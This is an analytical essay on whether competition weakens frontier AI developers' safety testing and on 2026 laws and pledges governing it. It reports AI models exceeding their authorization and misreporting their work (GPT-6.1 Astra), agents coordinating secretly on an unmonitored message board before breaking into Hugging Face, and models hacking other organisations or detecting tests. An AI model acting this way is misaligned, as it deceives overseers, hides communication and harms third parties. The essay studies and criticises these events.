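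Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in version 3.0, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. According to Gallagher, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

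Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the old rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous capability could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But if the pressure was real, a strict promise to pause can make a company's own test results less trustworthy. Removing the promise reduces the pressure, but a bad result then no longer obliges the company to stop.

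By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the four had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three wanted several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to go first. Alder and Birch are in the same position because both would prefer that they both test, but neither wants to be the only one.

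These explanations are somewhat suspect, since a company that wants to do less anyway can use its rivals as an excuse. A prediction made beforehand is better evidence. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, wrote that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for huge training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns.

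Developers retreated mainly on what they would do if a test went badly. They went on publishing system cards and inviting testers, and Anthropic promised regular risk reports in the same policy revision that removed its commitment to pause. Publishing a report puts a company at much less of a competitive disadvantage than pausing does, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if competition explained the changes.

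### Models that companies held back

Competition does not decide everything, since in April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could have won it customers, and gave it only to selected organisations. MacRumors (2026), which names Apple as one of them, explains that a model able to find security flaws could also exploit them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser and written working exploits for them, with some runs costing less than $50. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public.

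Anthropic therefore went about two months without selling its strongest model to most customers. This was a real cost, but it was limited because the company could still sell its older models, and the news that it had built something too dangerous to release was good advertising. Restricting access also protected Anthropic, because an attack carried out with Mythos could have badly damaged its reputation.

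On 7 August, Axios reported that OpenAI was delaying GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had insisted only days earlier that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, and that both companies were preparing to go public.

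OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first report. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), businesses got the model first so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. Semafor also reports OpenAI's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, so by OpenAI's own account, it was still in the lead after the delay.

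Later that month OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra altogether, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy, but did not quite meet the bar for "staying within scope and authorization" or for how it reported its work to users. The cancellation came shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, when a new flagship would have been especially welcome.

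This is the strongest case against the idea that competition always overrides safety, but it has two weaknesses. First, the delay was short. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new flagship, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have been released. GPT-6 Astra remained on sale in the meantime. Second, paying customers would have noticed the faults. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so a company that cared only about sales might have cancelled it too. The evidence would be stronger if a company withheld a model because it helped people make weapons, even though customers loved it.

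Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the cancellation but did not want to depend on companies making such choices. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight of how companies make these decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But a carmaker that did so would face recalls and lawsuits, the kind of penalty that leads Alder and Birch to test.

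Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

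Critics doubted that the training delay would achieve much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thought this slightly too low, but put more weight on another measure, Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to do AI research. The group expected this wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of fastest progress.

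Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, argued about whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, and a third expected staff to expose the pause if it were a sham. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing how Anthropic uses its computers during those weeks.

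Lifland's estimate measures the benefit to safety, not the cost to Anthropic. Six weeks without a new model could lose the company customers even if it hardly affects when dangerous capabilities arrive. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company went public. ABC News gives no reason for the rise.

All these delays lasted weeks or a couple of months, and both companies kept selling earlier models. So they show that a leading developer will accept some commercial loss for safety, but not what it would do if caution meant falling far behind.

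### Can companies compete to be safer?

Amodei believes competition can also improve safety, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", and says this works partly through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. In the example, losing recruits is the reputational penalty for skipping the test.

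In at least one case, a developer quickly promised to match a rival's safety commitment. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", independent experts with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a great idea and promised that "we will do the same", in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators. METR's researchers examined its internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Altman's promise is weaker evidence, because a promise is easy to make and researchers OpenAI had dismissed were still urging it to keep this one a month later.

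Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring mechanism but worries that it may mislead other companies. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whichever practice they think it wants to hear about, and other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about such practices. The larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to pull others along, which also speeds up the race. If even the best company's practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, pulling others along is not worth speeding up the race. Amodei accepts the tension but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

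### What else could explain the record?

Competition alone can't explain why companies that face the same rivals behave differently. The Future of Life Institute's panel, which ranked Anthropic first, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company's culture and its leaders' convictions explain these differences better. They also fit the two-company example, because a developer whose staff and customers chose it for its caution has more to lose by being careless.

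Narrow definitions let companies do less without openly breaking a promise. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and the company admitted deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, including former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, said the text was not ambiguous. A company also needs a motive to do less, and competition is the obvious one.

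Staff departures explain the record less well. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling much more capable AI, resigned in May 2024, the month the company released GPT-4o without a system card. He wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". If losing such people had been decisive, OpenAI's reporting should have kept getting worse, but by autumn 2026 the company was publishing cards for more releases than ever. Departures like Leike's may be as much a result of commercial pressure as a cause of weaker practices.

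Fear of liability could strengthen or weaken safety practices. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, Google and others over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. A company that skipped its tests would look careless in court, but one that found a danger, published it and released the model anyway would give plaintiffs evidence against it. Lawyers might therefore favour thorough testing and guarded publication. That would be consistent with some of the gaps in system cards, but direct evidence is lacking. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave existing liability in place, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient.

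Political change fits the timing of the late and missing system cards in 2025. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI that January, before those lapses, and the officials who had secured the developers' 2023 promises were no longer in office to ask about them. But DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model alarmed American developers around the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of weaker political pressure from that of stronger competition.

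In 2026, incidents had the clearest effect. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a message board that staff didn't know about, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI paused training for two weeks and expanded its close monitoring, which had covered only the "highest risk workloads". Stanciuc adds that it suspended tool-use training for its most capable models. Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had hacked other organisations. Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, used these hacks to argue for a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to his office's website.

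Incidents like these increase the likely penalty for carelessness for every developer at once. They help explain why OpenAI documented more of its models in 2026 than in 2025 and held two back, even though it was releasing models faster. Competition alone would not explain this, because the rivalry had not eased. But a bad release was now likely to bring a heavier penalty, both from customers and from a government that had begun to intervene.

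### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Researchers have measured the results of self-regulation in the American chemical industry. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies feared strict new laws. In 1989 their trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to join. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, taking account of the size and type of their plants. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

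In those years, no outside inspector checked whether members followed the programme's codes, and the association did not effectively punish members that ignored them. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner plants, just as Alder can benefit from a hurried test that looks like a full one. The association later required outside certification.

American nuclear operators chose a stricter design when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other operators. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the institute grades the plants and how chief executives learn one another's results at a private meeting. Bad grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs. The average American reactor shut down automatically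 about seven times in 1980 and about once a year by the mid-1990s.

The nuclear figures are weaker evidence than King and Lenox's comparison, because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders to compare them with. The government regulator also became stricter after the accident, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. Still, the two programmes differed in ways that plausibly mattered. INPO inspected plants, had ways to punish bad results, and was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. The operators also depended on each other, as Rees's title suggests, because another serious accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power across the country.

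AI developers' promises look more like early Responsible Care. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI and related technologies, and considers frontier developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. Rost adds that we can't tell from the comparison whether such arrangements struggle because of their design or because very capable models are hard to oversee. The companies chose to make their commitments voluntary, so at least the design could change. Embedded evaluators would be a step towards INPO's system if they could report freely and bad findings had consequences.

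The nuclear comparison has limits. In the 1980s most American utilities had a local monopoly, so an operator lost no customers by showing a neighbour how to run a reactor more safely. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and their technical knowledge is a large part of what they sell. Nuclear inspectors could build on years of experience with similar reactors, while AI evaluators have to replace their tests every few months, and a model may detect that it is being tested. INPO covered every operator whose accident could have harmed the American industry, whereas an American agreement on AI would leave out the Chinese developers.

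Direct competition does not always make an industry less safe. From the late 1990s, about half of America's reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power on competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not deteriorate after the change of ownership and improved on some measures. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so the new owners had a commercial interest in preventing faults.

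AI developers have a similar interest in preventing some faults. Customers will leave a company whose agent deletes the wrong files or lies about its work, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over faults of this kind. Customers have much less reason to leave a company whose model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, since the model may still work well for them. Competition therefore gives developers little reason to test thoroughly for such dangers, and the penalty has to come from outside the market.

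## Has law replaced the voluntary promises?

The law now imposes part of that penalty. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model, and New York will require the same from January 2027. The European Union's rules go further and call for outsiders to test the most advanced models. But none of these laws requires developers to give a government access to new models before release, so government testing still depends on voluntary agreements.

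| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Publish a report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Full report to the EU's AI Office, public summary only where necessary |
| Disclose whether outsiders tested it | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the AI Office |
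| Have outsiders test it | No | No | Yes, with two exceptions |
| Give a government access before release | No | No | No |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Presumed to include those over 10²⁵ |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

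### The duty to publish a report

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

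SB 53 requires developers to publish the report before or when they make the model available to others, a deadline that the 2023 and 2024 promises lacked. If the law had been in force in 2025, and the models had been above its threshold, xAI would have broken it by publishing the Grok 4 card 42 days late. Google would have had a harder time defending the delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the law has no general exception for "experimental" releases. It does exempt giving a model to others mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it, but that hardly describes a free public release.

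OpenAI didn't write a system card for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". Under SB 53, that reason would be valid only if training the model had taken no more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of whether a stronger model was already on sale. This rule is clearer than the White House wording of 2023, but outsiders often can't check whether a model exceeds the limit. In the 2025 transparency index, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned any points for disclosing its computing power.

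SB 53 does little to settle the dispute over Pro settings. Developers must publish a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but they explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial. OpenAI and Google can therefore keep making that judgment themselves.

The required report is also narrower than most system cards. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer could comply without mentioning bias, privacy or users who talk about suicide. It may also redact trade secrets and security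 details, but must describe the kind of information it left out and why.

The 2023 promises covered only public releases, but SB 53 also covers models that developers use internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. These summaries are confidential.

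New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced most of the original text with language from California's law. It also lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

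A few differences from California's law could matter in practice. New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could therefore ask for more information without a new law.

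The EU's approach is almost the reverse of California's, because the regulator learns a great deal and the public may learn little. The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce the risks. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late.

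Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer could therefore send the AI Office hundreds of pages and publish nothing, if it could justify treating publication as unnecessary.

The code is clearer than SB 53 on Pro settings, however. A developer must update its report when a change seriously undermines its case that the model is safe, and Samwald and colleagues list an increase in the computing power a model uses to answer as one change that could do this. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. European officials might therefore receive an assessment of a Pro model that has no public system card.

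### Only the EU asks for outside tests

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer has to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that none were. Its framework also has to describe its approach to using third parties, but neither law sets a minimum for their involvement. New York came closer to requiring outside checks because its original bill included an audit requirement, but lawmakers removed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

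The EU code asks developers to bring in qualified, independent evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reported that the first draft named the AI Office as a possible tester. The final version assigns testing to outside evaluators in general and allows two exceptions.

A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the new model can't score meaningfully higher on the relevant capability tests, and the developer must not foresee any materially different danger. This would probably cover a cheaper model like GPT-4.1 if a stronger one already had a full assessment. A developer is also exempt if it has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. In that case, it must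 account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could be important because a handful of organisations do most of the outside testing, and they are already stretched by the pace of releases. If several companies launch in the same month, some companies may be able to say truthfully that no outside tester was available.

The code offers evaluators more than any of the earlier promises did. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows 20 business days for most evaluations. It also calls for access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's reasoning and internal activity. Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' test queries without permission, one of the protections UK AISI asks for. Much of this was still missing in practice at the end of 2025.

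A developer that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the AI Act, but must show in some other way that it complies. When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed all three chapters. Meta had refused. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, but that is the chapter that covers the testing and reports examined here. No Chinese developer was on the list.

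SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This protection does not cover communications with evaluators such as METR, so the three researchers OpenAI dismissed after a dispute over communications with METR could not have relied on it for those communications alone. Other whistleblower laws might have helped them.

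### Government access is still voluntary

No American law requires a developer to submit a model for testing before release, and the executive order of June 2026 expressly avoids creating such a requirement. Britain has the most experienced government testers, but it has no such law either. The chairs of the EU code pointed out in their statement on the code that UK AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce".

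The EU has a weaker version of the power. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model to check whether its developer complies with the AI Act or to investigate a systemic risk. It could use this power to examine a model that is already causing concern, but the power doesn't provide for routine testing before every launch. Using it also requires skilled staff. The chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and copying UK AISI's high pay and rapid hiring.

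### What has happened to companies accused of breaking the law?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework appeared to require. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the meaning of one sentence in OpenAI's framework became a legal question, where before 2026 the dispute would have been about a company's promises.

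Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI had judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that the model could not work alone long enough to need the extra safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity in its own rules before the launch. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the accusation has become public.

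The case reveals a weakness in the law. A company with a vague framework can more easily argue that it followed it, and SB 53 does not penalise false statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law only requires companies to follow a plan that they choose and may change, and to be honest about it.

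California acted much more visibly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in mid-November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

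Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta also called the company a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community. That claim rests on law far older than SB 53. The suit is therefore better evidence that a state will sue a developer over unsafe testing than it is evidence that SB 53 works.

SB 53 is a poor fit for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That might apply to agents that left one another notes on a message board their developer didn't know about, but OpenAI could contest it. The EU code asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity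 breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

By late August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it became law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was under heavy pressure over the break-in, so the request may have been partly an attempt to repair its reputation. A developer that expects to spend more on safety anyway also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to face the same costs.

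Private plaintiffs can't enforce SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties, but they can use it to support other claims. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a class action over the break-in that accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by pointing out that its agents acted on their own. If a court accepts this argument, the law could cost developers more through private lawsuits than through its own fines.

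Those fines are small. In the example of Alder and Birch, a company gained $30 million by skipping a test, so even if it were sure to be fined $1 million, it would still be $29 million better off. Gallagher makes a similar point by comparing the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion and Anthropic's annual revenue of almost $20 billion. The EU could fine a company with that revenue up to $600 million. A 5% chance of the maximum fine would cancel out a gain of $30 million.

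The Commission has had the power to impose these fines on developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Four months is too short to tell how strictly it will use that power, especially since its staff may need months to examine a single developer's report.

### Attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI since before SB 53 took effect. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

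An executive order can't repeal a state law, though agencies can challenge one in court. Congress could override both laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them. Gallagher points out that the recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards to replace them.

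Supporters of stricter federal rules have not succeeded either. A bill to make federal review of new models mandatory was blocked in September 2026. By the end of that month Congress was at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that new technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

This uncertainty weakens the state laws, because a developer that expects Congress to override them within a year or two has less reason to build an expensive compliance system. But the leading developers already publish most of what the two states require, so they would save little by waiting.

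### The White House Accord

Instead of backing a law, the administration went back to promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

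1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and measures to stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
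4. An independent committee of the board that oversees this work, receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. According to its text, though, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

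On 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. The minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors are supposed to check, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. That gap could be harmless, since an audit takes longer than a month, but a company can't choose an auditor for its experience with the final standards.

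The accord covers some things the state laws leave out. It calls for an outside check, which neither California nor New York requires, and it applies during training, before a model is released. But it does not call for companies to publish a system card or give a government access to their models. The outside auditor assesses the company's controls, so it could approve them without running its own tests of what the model can do. The auditor reports to the board, and the public may never see the results.

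The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would legally require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. Lawmakers introduced the bill on 29 July and sent it to a committee. The verifier would see unredacted documents, assess whether the developer had followed its framework and publish a summary of its findings within 60 days. The developer could not make payment depend on the results. From 2029, it would have to choose a state-accredited verifier.

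Even this bill would leave much to the developers, since the verifier would mainly check a company's conduct against the company's own rules. The verifier would also have to point out any rules too unclear to check, which might have helped with the wording that caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Does the legal minimum become the maximum?

SB 53 contains the main argument for turning the voluntary promises into law. In it, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. On this view, a law only has to stop companies from abandoning their existing practices and make those that lag behind catch up. For example, SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

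Critics worry that a law can also make companies promise less. If a company can be fined for breaking a detailed commitment but not for having a vague one, its lawyers will prefer the vague one. Gallagher thinks this has already happened at Anthropic. The company had endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The new document sets out levels of risk but does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and two months later Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from it.

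This is good evidence that the law changed how Anthropic wrote its commitments, but weaker evidence that the law made the company less safe. Anthropic blamed competition for dropping the pause, and its main rivals weakened similar pledges. Having a separate legal document may also have let Anthropic keep an ambitious policy that its lawyers would otherwise have wanted to weaken. SB 53 still applies indirectly to the voluntary policy, because it forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could face penalties if it claimed to follow the policy and didn't.

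Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, sees the law's lack of detail as a possible strength. He argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. His argument is supported by how quickly many tests become outdated. A law that named the hacking challenges OpenAI used in 2025 would already require a test that is no longer very informative. But lawmakers could still set rules for things that change more slowly, such as how long evaluators get to test a model or whether they may publish their findings.

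Gallagher suggests borrowing from financial accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which governments would set the goals and license competing private bodies to work out the methods, but no such system exists yet.

The EU code requires frameworks to be at least "state of the art", so that the minimum rises as practices improve. If one company develops a better method, regulators can expect the others to match it. But this only helps while some developers keep improving. If all the leading companies dropped the same practice, a regulator would find it harder to insist that it was still the state of the art.

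The system cards published since January 2026 don't support the fear that companies would cut their reports to the legal minimum. OpenAI's cards include long sections on alignment, name outside evaluators and even report UK AISI's successful attacks, though a summary would have satisfied California law. Anthropic published a full report in August on the risks of using its models internally, although SB 53 requires only a confidential summary.

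It is harder to show that the law improved the cards. OpenAI published all of its 2026 flagship cards on release day, as SB 53 requires, but it had already done so for GPT-5 in August 2025, before California's governor signed the law. The EU's duties took effect five days before GPT-5's release, so European law may have had some influence, and so may the criticism of the late cards that spring.

System card coverage barely changed at first after SB 53 took effect. In the first ten weeks, Google released its Deep Think update and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, neither with its own system card. Both companies could argue that these models were not substantially modified. OpenAI has since documented more of its smaller releases, but mostly after the summer's incidents, when it had several other reasons to be careful.
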